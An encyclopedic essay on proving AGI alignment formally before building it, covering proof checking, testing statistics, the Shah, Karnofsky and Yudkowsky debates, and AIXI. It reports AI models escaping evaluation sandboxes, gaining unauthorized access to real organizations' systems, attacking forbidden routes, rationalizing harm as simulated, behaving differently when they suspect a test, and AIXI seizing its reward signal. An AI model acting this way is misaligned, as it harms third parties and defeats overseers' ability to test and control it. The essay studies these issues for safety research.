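# Formal proofs of full alignment before building AGI: the "proof-checked" strategy and its critics

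## The proposal and what a formal proof establishes

The proof-checked strategy aims to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe by building it only after researchers have defined full alignment mathematically and proved that the design has it. AGI here means an AI that can do almost anything a capable human mind can. Full alignment means that the AI reliably pursues what its makers or humanity would want, in every situation it can reach. The strategy developed in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a small research group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, largely through the writing of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and his colleagues thought that an AI might become superintelligent, far exceeding the best humans in nearly every field, by rewriting its own program. They wanted its goals to remain unchanged as it did so.

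In its strong form, the strategy requires developers to prove full alignment before they build an AGI. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala summarized the institute's plan in two steps: "Develop the perfect theory", then use the theory to build a safe, working AGI before anyone else builds one. Developers would not build a design that had passed every test but lacked a proof, or one whose proof covered only part of what matters.

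The institute committed itself in print to somewhat less than the strong form of the proposal. It called its goal Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay so. Its slogan, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), began "If we prove it correct, it might work" and continued that without a proof it definitely won't, which makes proof necessary but not sufficient. In the same post, MIRI conceded that nobody can ever build a "provably friendly" AGI in the strongest sense, because the mathematical statement of friendliness may leave something out and the reasoning may contain a mistake. It also raised the possibility of proving things only about the top control layer of an AGI and leaving the rest unverified.

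### Weaker claims with similar names

An argument that defeats the strong form may leave several more modest ideas standing, so it helps to keep them apart from the start.

Proving one property of an AI is a much smaller task than proving full alignment. In the blog post *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that an AGI might provably keep its initial goal system while it revises and improves itself. He called this property steadfastness and pointed out that it doesn't depend on what the goals are, which means that an AI with terrible goals could also be provably steadfast.

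Other researchers propose proving things about an AI's actions rather than its goals. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro start from the observation that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. A later family of proposals, called Guaranteed Safe AI, takes a similar approach, in which people use an AI's output only if it comes with a proof of safety.

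Many people only want more theory before anyone builds AGI. A theorem can sharpen a vague concept or bound one kind of error without being a step towards a final proof of alignment. Yudkowsky's later pessimism does not depend on the proof-checked strategy. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he explains that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he does not mean "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. He argues that, with existing techniques, nobody is on course to build a powerful AGI that reliably avoids killing everyone.

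### A small program and its proof

Take a medical pump that must never give a patient more than 100 units of a drug. Its program keeps a running total:

```
total = 0
for each request d:
    if total + d <= 100:
        deliver d
        total = total + d
```

The specification is the exact mathematical statement of the property to prove. In this example, it is that the amount delivered is at most 100 after any number of requests. There are infinitely many possible sequences of requests, so testing can try only some of them, but a proof covers every sequence in two steps. First, before any request, the total and the amount delivered are both 0. Second, suppose that after some number of requests the total equals the amount delivered and is at most 100. When the next request arrives, if total + d is at most 100, both quantities rise by d and stay within the limit. If total + d is more than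 100, nothing changes. The property therefore holds after any number of requests.

Most mathematicians would accept that paragraph as a proof, but it is not yet a formal one. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales defines a formal proof as one that supplies every logical inference back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition even for routine steps. Such proofs are tedious to read, so a computer checks them. Hales describes the HOL Light system, which has three mathematical axioms and ten rules of inference. One rule permits the step from "a = b" and "b = c" to "a = c", and the others are about as simple. The system's proof checker is its kernel, the part of the software that applies these rules, which takes fewer than 500 lines of code.

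The kernel's small size matters because it limits how much code people have to trust. The programs that search for proofs can be huge, clever and buggy, but HOL Light can create a theorem only through the kernel, which rejects invalid proofs.

### Every theorem has an "if"

Hales writes a theorem in HOL Light as

$$\{p_1, \ldots, p_k\} \vdash q$$

where the terms on the left are assumptions and *q* is the conclusion. The notation is a fair picture of formal verification in general, meaning any proof that a system, described mathematically, meets its specification. For the pump, *q* is "the amount delivered is at most 100". The left side is longer than it looked. Nothing but the program may change the total. The pump must deliver exactly what the program orders. Every request must be zero or more, since a request for −50 units would lower the total without taking anything back out of the patient.

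The proof also assumed that "+" means ordinary addition. Suppose the pump's chip stores whole numbers in eight bits, so that they run from −128 to 127 and wrap around to −128 after 127. The patient has had 90 units and requests 40 more. The true sum is 130, but the chip computes −126, which is below 100, and delivers the dose, bringing the patient's total to 130 units. The proof contains no error, but it applies to a machine with unlimited integers, and this chip's integers are limited.

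Professional programmers have made this mistake. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that a textbook binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list, contained a bug even though the textbook's author had proved it correct and tested it. The routine adds two positions in the list and halves the result. On lists of about a billion items or more, the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can hold and come out negative. The bug went unnoticed for two decades, and Bloch's own version for the Java language had it for about nine years.

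Sometimes the assumption is an open mathematical question. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor a certain large number. Cryptographers call such a system provably secure, although MIRI notes that nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

A specification can also be wrong, in which case the proof guarantees the wrong behavior. If the safe dose for a child is 40 units, the theorem about the pump still holds even though the pump could give the child an unsafe dose. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in open dispute with the developers of a formally verified cryptography library, reported a case in which the mathematical specification of a decompression step used the wrong rounding constant. Code that matched the specification would have computed the wrong function.

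That leaves the checker, which is itself a program and can have bugs. The best systems have had very few, which Hales put at three to five each over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof that anyone had to retract because of such a bug, and it was in a system he did not rank among the best. In July 2026, however, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed two kernel bugs within a week, each of which could let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found the bug described in Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ramana Kumar found the one described in the release note of 28 July.

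The usual remedy is a second checker. As the Lean developers (2026) point out, a disagreement between independently written kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Hales calculated that if *n* checkers each wrongly accept a bad proof with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, they all fail together with probability roughly *pⁿ*. This approach works for honest mistakes but less well against someone looking for holes. Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both the July bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in a second checker, so the independence assumption is not safe to rely on when the proof's author might want to deceive.

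Proof still has value, as an experiment from April 2026 shows. AI agents had written a compression program in Lean and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent attacked the program with over 105 million test runs and found no memory faults in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program relies on and every Lean proof assumes is correct.

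### The chip analogy

The idea of applying this machinery to an AI's goals goes back to a chapter drafted by Yudkowsky (2006) and later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Some people thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could always rewrite its code and remove any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's goals does not give one a motive to do so. For example, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people murdered.

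But an AI could alter its goals by accident. Yudkowsky looked to chip design for a way to prevent this. A chip with 155 million transistors has to be right the first time, because the maker cannot patch it afterwards. Engineers therefore prove designs correct. A human picks the next intermediate result to aim for, a theorem prover fills in the formal steps, and a simple verifier checks them. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine these abilities when it modifies itself, inventing large changes as a human designer does and checking them as reliably as the verifier does.

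Formal proof is attractive because small risks of error add up over many steps. Suppose an AI makes a million changes to itself, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals. The chance that the goals survive is then (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, so even very careful work at each step is not enough. Risk doesn't build up this way in a formal proof, because every step rests on the same axioms and the same checker. If those are sound, the ten-billionth step is as safe as the tenth. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI later quoted. He argued that if the axiom system is consistent, a longer proof is no less reliable, and "There are no independent sources of failure."

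In 2006 he offered this as one way an AI might stay stable, and said he would not explore it in detail. By December 2008 he was saying that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was through self-modification that was provably correct, or at least provably noncatastrophic.

Yudkowsky also said that the proofs would not supply the good goals. In a comment on the idea of *a certifiably friendly AI*, he wrote that the proof techniques are meant to preserve the programmers' friendly intent while they build the AI and while it modifies itself. The techniques he had in mind would not work on a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence. In the chapter's terms, proof defends against technical failure, where an AI does not work the way its builders think it does, but helps much less against philosophical failure, where the builders succeed in building the wrong thing.

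### Guaranteeing motives or guaranteeing results

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed seeking guarantees about what an AI is trying to achieve. They gave up on guaranteeing that it will make the future go well, since that depends on everything in the future. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could establish by inspecting it that it would win, because the result also depended on Kasparov, but an inspection might well show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones.

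They are hopeful because code runs on a chip, which is an almost perfectly deterministic environment. What an agent tries to do, including how it rewrites itself, depends on the code and the chip, while the results depend on the whole world. They add that an agent whose tactic fails can update its picture of the world and try again, but a single bad rewrite among a million may destroy its motivation to do so.

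The narrower target makes a proof far more plausible, but the proof would not rule out great harm, because an AI with provably good motives can still be badly mistaken about the world. Deep Blue is also an easier case, because the rules of chess define a win exactly, while no comparable rules define what humanity would want. A theorem about an AI that "tries" to bring that about would also need a mathematical definition of trying.

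A proof of full alignment would therefore need at least the following, which the later sections take in turn after the advocates' case against relying on tests:

- a specification, which states in mathematics what the AI should pursue and what it means to pursue it
- an argument that the property survives self-modification, when the AI's successors may be smarter than anything that wrote the original proof
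- a description of the agent exact enough to reason about, and a kind of agent for which the proof is possible at all
- a link to the physical world, where chips fail and where the AI's goals have to refer to real people and not just to symbols in its memory
- enough time to finish all of this before somebody builds an AGI without it

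## Why advocates say testing is not enough

In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, opened an online discussion by separating two claims that people make when they say powerful AI needs proof-level guarantees. The normative claim is that extinction would be so bad, and AI is a plausible enough cause of it, that building powerful AI without such guarantees would be irresponsible. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people run a powerful AI without something like a proof that it will be beneficial. Shah was unsure about the normative claim and disagreed with the empirical one. Some people had told him they agreed with the empirical claim, but after further discussion they turned out to hold the normative one.

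Someone can accept the normative claim and still expect an unproved AGI to turn out fine, just as passengers would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing even though it would probably land safely. The claim assumes that waiting does less harm than the risk it avoids, and that no evidence easier to obtain than a proof would bring the risk low enough. Shah doubted the first assumption, because powerful AI might bring great benefits sooner and reduce other extinction risks. He also thought the claim made little difference to his own decisions, since he expected somebody to deploy AGI with less confidence than anyone would like.

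The empirical claim needs much more support. Shah sketched an argument for it: a powerful AI will change the world too much to have a neutral effect, so the outcome will be either very good or very bad. Bad outcomes are far more likely because human values are fragile, so a small error in stating them can ruin the result. On this argument, only a proof can provide enough evidence to rule out every bad outcome. Shah said he would probably agree if developers had to write down a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and hand it to a machine that maximized it perfectly, but he thought they had many other options.

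### The one-attempt argument

Engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is stronger. Advocates of proof argue that this process would end with an AGI able to overpower humanity, because nobody could correct the mistake afterward. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve Friendly AI and faced no penalty for guessing wrong.

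Testers can safely test an AI that is too weak to take over, but they don't see what it would do if it could. Testing an AI that is strong enough is dangerous because it could take over during the test. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, helps only if it can contain an AI that may be smarter than the sandbox's builders.

The one-attempt argument assumes that a single failure would be irreversible. In the 2019 discussion, a participant who doubted that people could learn alignment by trial and error guessed at two reasons others might think they could. Developers might keep an AGI confined even when it was in use, or other AIs might stop one that went rogue. The participant objected that confinement seemed likely to make the AI much less useful, and that the policing AIs might go rogue too. Shah replied that neither idea was his reason. The worry about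 policing AIs is serious if all the AIs come from similar training, because they may share a flaw. If they fail independently, though, the others could contain one failure, and the one-attempt argument is much weaker.

### Goals that look right in the laboratory

Suppose developers train a neural network to recognize smiling faces and build an AI that tries to produce as many of them as it can. In the laboratory, its best option is to make the scientists smile, so it seems friendly. With enough power, it could cover the world with cameras pointed at pictures of smiles. Its goal is the same and it has deceived nobody, but it now has more options, and people no longer like the one that scores highest. Tests on the weak version cannot distinguish a goal of making people happy from a goal of producing smiles, since both lead to the same behavior in the laboratory.

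A participant who accepted the empirical claim compared this to making a wish to a genie smarter than the wisher. An intuitive argument that the wording is safe, plus a few tests, would still leave loopholes that only the genie could find. Weaker AIs are safer in this respect only to the extent that they cannot grant the dangerous wishes.

Deception makes testing even harder. An AI whose goals differ from its makers', whatever those goals are, has a reason to behave well during tests if it expects them to correct it when they find out. It would then pass the same tests as a good AI.

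Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, thought an AI's behavior might change abruptly near the upper end of human-level generality, where it can understand its whole training process and its own goals. He saw mathematical analysis as the only way to make good guesses about such systems. Another participant argued that nobody can extrapolate from experiments on current AIs to superintelligent ones without a mathematical theory connecting them, and that once superintelligent programs exist to experiment on, it will probably be too late.

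### How much proof the advocates ask for

MIRI's slogan is that an AI might work with a proof but definitely won't without one. Yudkowsky put it more harshly in his 2012 reply, writing that "with no proofs at all, doom is guaranteed." He meant only a proof that an AI's self-modification is stable, not a proof that running the AI will be beneficial. The line still sounds like Shah's empirical claim, and it was the closest published example the computer engineer Wei Dai found when he looked for one. Yudkowsky added that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, because most goals that seem plausible would kill everyone even if proved stable. MIRI later denied that it demands proof at all.

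In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compared this to the ban on selling drugs without figures for how many patients will have bad side effects.

The comparison supports requiring a number, but it doesn't show that the number must come from a proof, since drug companies get theirs from trials on patients. Tegmark argues for proof because he thinks a superintelligent adversary, or a person using superintelligence, would find a way past any safeguard that merely makes harm difficult. He wants safeguards that make harm impossible under the laws of physics, an idea he developed with Steve Omohundro.

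### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them has liver failure. The true rate might still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a bound on it. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one test, and assume that it is the same in every test and that the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

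$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the drug causes liver failure in at most about one patient in a thousand.

The same formula applies to an AI. Showing that it fails at most once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that may not be enough if people use the AI many times and cannot afford one failure:

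| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in a million uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

A stricter confidence level adds less than one might expect. For 99.9 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.

These numbers are large, but software is cheap to test compared with drugs. If each test takes eight hours, one copy of an AI would need about 2,700 years to complete three million tests, while 10,000 copies would need about 100 days. AI companies already handle records on this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work.

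Testing assumes that the tests come from the same conditions as actual use, which is harder to ensure than a large enough number of tests. Suppose the tests represent 99.99 percent of the situations the AI will meet, and it always fails in the remaining 0.01 percent. It will then fail about once in 10,000 uses, and more tests drawn from the same situations will not reveal this. For an AGI, the missing situations might include every one in which it has the power to take over.

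The tests also have to be independent, so a million rewordings of one question count as far fewer than a million tests. And the count applies to one fixed system. If developers find a failure and retrain the model, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

### Smaller failures as warnings

Shah's main reply was that smaller failures will come before a catastrophic one. He expected the smaller failures, which might still be very bad, to have the same underlying cause, so developers would notice them, understand them and fix the problem. He thought this would apply to deception as well, because an AI built by training must at some point learn that working against its developers is to its advantage, and they could notice that happening.

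Shah expected critics to question whether developers would fix the cause of a failure or only patch the symptom. Demski's doubt was more basic. He saw no reason to think that every way a very capable system can fail will appear first in a weaker one, where people could survive it. An AI might pursue a fairly good proxy for what people want and behave well for years, until it became capable enough to find cases where the proxy differs from what they want. Shah answered that developers would know this pattern from ordinary cases, such as a recommender system that maximizes clicks in ways its makers never wanted, and would look for good reasons to think it wouldn't recur.

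Shah conceded, however, that this argument couldn't give him more than 99 percent confidence. His reply can therefore refute the empirical claim that catastrophe is inevitable without refuting the normative claim that going ahead is irresponsible. Even if early warnings reduce the chance of catastrophe to 2 percent, many people would still call it irresponsible to go ahead.

Demski defended a weaker position than the proof-checked strategy. He did not expect anyone to prove that an AI will be beneficial, and he agreed that proof and experiment are not the only choices. He thought a rough argument that an AI is dangerous is reason enough not to switch it on, but that switching it on requires a strong argument. That argument should rest on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true and together rule out catastrophe. Proofs could supply parts of it, such as limits on certain kinds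 of error in what a system learns.

### Confidence without a full proof

People board flights without proving that they will arrive, and Shah pointed out that they don't rely on trial and error either. He asked why AI should differ from rockets and cars, where he thought most confidence in safety came from expensive wind-tunnel and crash tests. The participant who had used the genie comparison disagreed, arguing that engineers start from principles they understand and use tests to check whether they have missed something. Engineers also add safety margins, for example by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which quantity to double to make an AI safer.

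On this view, proofs matter mainly as evidence of understanding. If researchers understood what it means for an AI to be aligned, a team of experts could produce the proofs in a year or two. If the experts can't, researchers probably don't understand the AI well enough to predict whether it is safe. Shah thought advocates underestimated the gap between testing one scenario and proving something about all of them. He doubted that a word like "deception" has an exact definition, although people can recognize clear cases. If he is right, tests for deception may be feasible even if proofs are not.

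Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for experiment in his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that activating an AGI based on a theory, without experimenting first, would be "the world's largest bet". He also expected the specification to be wrong. He preferred what he called a tool AI, which works out a plan and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, but doesn't carry it out. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he described a cycle in which people ask such an AI what its plan would do, adjust the program until the plan looks safe, and then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more only after many good results.

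Yudkowsky objected that people often can't judge a plan by reading it. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, they may have to trust the prediction. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells, though, so a plan to reorganize an economy or build a more capable AI is a better example. Nobody can fully test such a plan without carrying it out. Karnofsky's method works well when people can test the parts of a plan separately, but the one-attempt argument is about plans that don't allow this.

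Dai replied by comparing two ways researchers could spend their effort. To prove that running an AI will be beneficial, someone must first define "beneficial" mathematically, and the only way to gain confidence in that definition is for many competent people to look for flaws in it and find none. Those people could instead look for flaws directly in the AI's design. If they also proved or tested narrower properties, such as stable self-modification, they might end up about as confident.

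He granted that a definition is smaller than a whole AI, so there is less to search. But the proof might take enormous effort, and designing an AI so that a proof is possible might make it less competitive. He thought it was too early to say which approach was better. His argument shows that the proof-checked strategy can't avoid informal human judgment, although it may reduce how much people have to judge.

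### The failures of 2026

Events in 2026 partially tested Shah's prediction. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the disclosure led the company to review its own tests, and that it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

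That supports the first part of Shah's reply, since real failures came well before any catastrophe, but people were slower to notice them than he might have hoped. Anthropic reported in September that its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organization. The later search through 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

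Those four incidents are weak evidence of how often such models fail in general. A first-stage scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts, or about 2 percent, so in most of the others the model probably had no chance to do this kind of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in tests run in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately given the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, about 21 percent.

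Some of the tests also mistakenly ruled out the network that a model needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. Evaluators would not have predicted this even from a large number of clean transcripts.

Once it knew, the institute quickly paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it also tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. By October it could resume most testing. These changes are sensible, but an advocate of proof would call them patches, because they make a misbehaving model less able to do damage without changing its motives.

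The models themselves also improved, without any proof of alignment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

The rate is still about one scenario in 32, although a model will misbehave more often in scenarios built to tempt it than in ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that also uses weakened sandboxes and places something outside them that would help the model finish its task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as telling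 the model the sandbox's rules, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent.

### Did the models improve, or recognize the test?

Anthropic and the institute gave different accounts of why newer models did better in reconstructions of the July incident. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, thought a newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, might have improved partly because it was more aware that its alignment could be under evaluation. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these reconstructions because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

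This awareness is becoming common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected this, and only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would show how it behaves otherwise. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate without the suspicion would then be about 7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 works this way, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

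Researchers could measure how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior, but little such work has appeared for Mythos 5.2. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's audit connected this awareness to some concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, because a model that suspects an alignment test may become more careful, but Mythos 5 often justified attacking real people by claiming that they were simulated.

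Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues gave models information indicating that the target of an attack was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, the models said that continuing would cause real harm, but six of the seven often continued anyway when they resumed the task. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked a simpler question, whether the person was real, the gap was clear in only three models. Shah had suggested giving an AI a scenario and examining how it thinks, but said this would need much better tools for seeing inside AI systems. These results suggest that he was right about the tools, because the models' answers did not reliably predict their actions.

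The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret, which is a problem for anyone relying on a long record of clean tests. A proof that covered every input would avoid this problem, because it would apply whether or not the AI thought someone was testing it. Such a proof would first need an exact definition of good behavior.

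## Stating the theorem: a formal definition of alignment

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot confirm that the theorem means what people wanted it to mean, because that would require comparing the formula with something nobody has written down. With the drug pump, a doctor can read "at most 100 units" and notice that the number is wrong for a child. A formula for what humanity would want would be harder to check, because people know their own wishes only partly and would have to judge the formula by its consequences in situations nobody has ever been in.

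A seemingly small omission from the formula can do great harm. Suppose human welfare is the product of health and freedom, and an AI has ten units of effort to divide between them. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. The programmers forget about freedom and tell the AI to maximize health. A weak AI that can move only one unit from the even split lowers welfare to 6 × 4 = 24, which testers may not notice. A powerful AI moves everything to health, and welfare falls to 10 × 0 = 0. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) develops a theoretical model of how an imperfect encoding of human values can lead to catastrophe.

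### The 2012 exchange

Holden Karnofsky's first objection to the Singularity Institute, in 2012, concerned the specification. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument that its AI's utility function was friendly, believed the argument was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. If the institute then switched the AI on, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at more than 90 percent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this estimate.

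He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of safety. Cryptographers were still making both kinds of mistake after decades of research into such proofs. Dai expected a proof about an AGI to be much harder, and he did not think researchers would have decades to refine the methods.

Karnofsky thought Dai understated the danger. The formula might capture the programmers' values correctly, but those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the utility function might be fine while the AI's picture of the world was wrong, and the error might show only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. He wrote that, by the institute's own arguments, even a small error in any of these would probably lead to catastrophe.

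In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky agreed that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, but he rejected Karnofsky's 90 percent figure. He argued that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so people want a limited number of things and a definition can contain a limited number of traps. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful experts would miss one.

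A commenter asked how anyone knew the problem was finite, and pointed out that attackers had recently broken into the Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs. Even a finite list of traps can be too long for the people checking it. Chrome's code is finite, and its developers still missed all 14 bugs.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely experts were to get the whole definition right. Suppose a definition has 50 parts, all of which must be right. If the experts get each part right 95 percent of the time, independently, the whole definition is right with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate of a 90 percent chance of failure. At 99.8 percent per part, that probability rises to about 90 percent. Neither man had evidence about the number of parts or the error rate, so Karnofsky's estimate and Yudkowsky's optimism were both guesses.

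In a thread titled *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, some participants worried that an almost correct definition could be worse than none. An AI with goals unrelated to people might kill everyone, but one with a nearly correct definition might keep people alive in terrible conditions. One participant thought the easiest way to build such an AI would be to attempt a friendly one and get a sign wrong, so that it minimizes something it should maximize. Others answered that not trying was more dangerous, since an AI built without a definition would almost certainly have bad goals. Nobody offered a way to estimate how likely an almost correct definition is.

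### An exact goal that goes wrong

AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows how an exact goal can still be the wrong one. No computer could run it, but its definition leaves nothing vague. At each step the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then chooses an action. It considers every program that could have produced its inputs so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, it scores a plan π as

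$$V(\pi) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R_q(\pi)$$

where the sum runs over the programs *q* that fit the past inputs, ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, and *R*<sub>q</sub>(π) is the total reward that *q* predicts if the agent follows the plan. AIXI follows the plan with the highest score.

The formula treats the world only as a source of inputs. Suppose the programmers send a reward of 1 on each day that AIXI does good work, and honest work earns it on 95 percent of days, for a total of 950 over 1,000 days. AIXI could instead spend ten days taking over the wire that carries the reward, with a 99 percent chance of success, and then send itself a reward every day. This plan earns 0.99 × 990, or about 980, so AIXI takes the wire. It also has a reason to stop anyone from taking the wire back. According to Yudkowsky, after some discussion with the institute's staff, Hutter came to accept that AIXI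 would kill its users and seize its reward button.

A mathematician could prove that AIXI maximizes expected reward, but the theorem would not protect people from AIXI if it tried to seize control of its reward signal.

### Goals about things outside the AI

Programmers can easily replace the reward with another function of the inputs, such as a sensor's temperature reading, but then the agent can warm the sensor instead of the house. To pursue a goal about the house itself, the agent has to identify the house in its model of the world, and AIXI's programmers don't choose that model. The programs in the sum only have to predict the next input, so none of them needs a variable that stands for a house. As Yudkowsky explained in the comments on his reply, one program might model atoms, another quantum fields, and another something no human has thought of.

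He proposed a much simpler version of the problem. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. Anyone who knows about the grid can write a short program that counts gliders. The hard part is defining an agent that tries to make gliders but must work out for itself what its universe is made of. The agent might find an equally accurate description of its universe that has no cells, and the counting program would have nothing to count. In 2012 nobody could define such an agent, even with unlimited computing power.

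Karnofsky answered that ordinary software works despite similar limits. Google Maps has limited inputs and calculates in ways its users couldn't follow, yet it makes useful predictions about real roads. Yudkowsky granted that other designs need not share AIXI's problem. But the makers of Google Maps chose its concepts, such as roads and junctions, in advance. An AI that makes scientific discoveries must be able to replace the concepts it started with while keeping the same goal.

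Even a request for information can depend on human values. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Each plan has far too many effects to list, so an AI describing them has to know that the music matters, or it may leave out the loss. Today's language models would probably mention the music, since they have learned from text what people care about. That makes them more useful, but it doesn't provide a definition to put in a theorem.

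### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can write down what people want, a definition might instead describe how to find out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a definition of this kind as the objective for Friendly AI. In an example used on the forum LessWrong to explain the idea, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this can conclude that Fred really wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

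The full proposal extends this to everyone. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes it, the AI predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole, finds the desires that converge, and uses them to generate its utility function.

One way to formalize this is to write *w* for a person's present wishes and *E* for one step of improvement. The AI then needs *E*(*w*), *E*(*E*(*w*)) and so on until the wishes settle, and then the overlap between different people's settled wishes. Nobody has written down *E*. The wishes might never settle, or they might depend on the order of the steps. Someone who reads a lot of history and then makes new friends may end up with different wishes than if they had made the friends first, and the definition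 would have to specify which wishes count.

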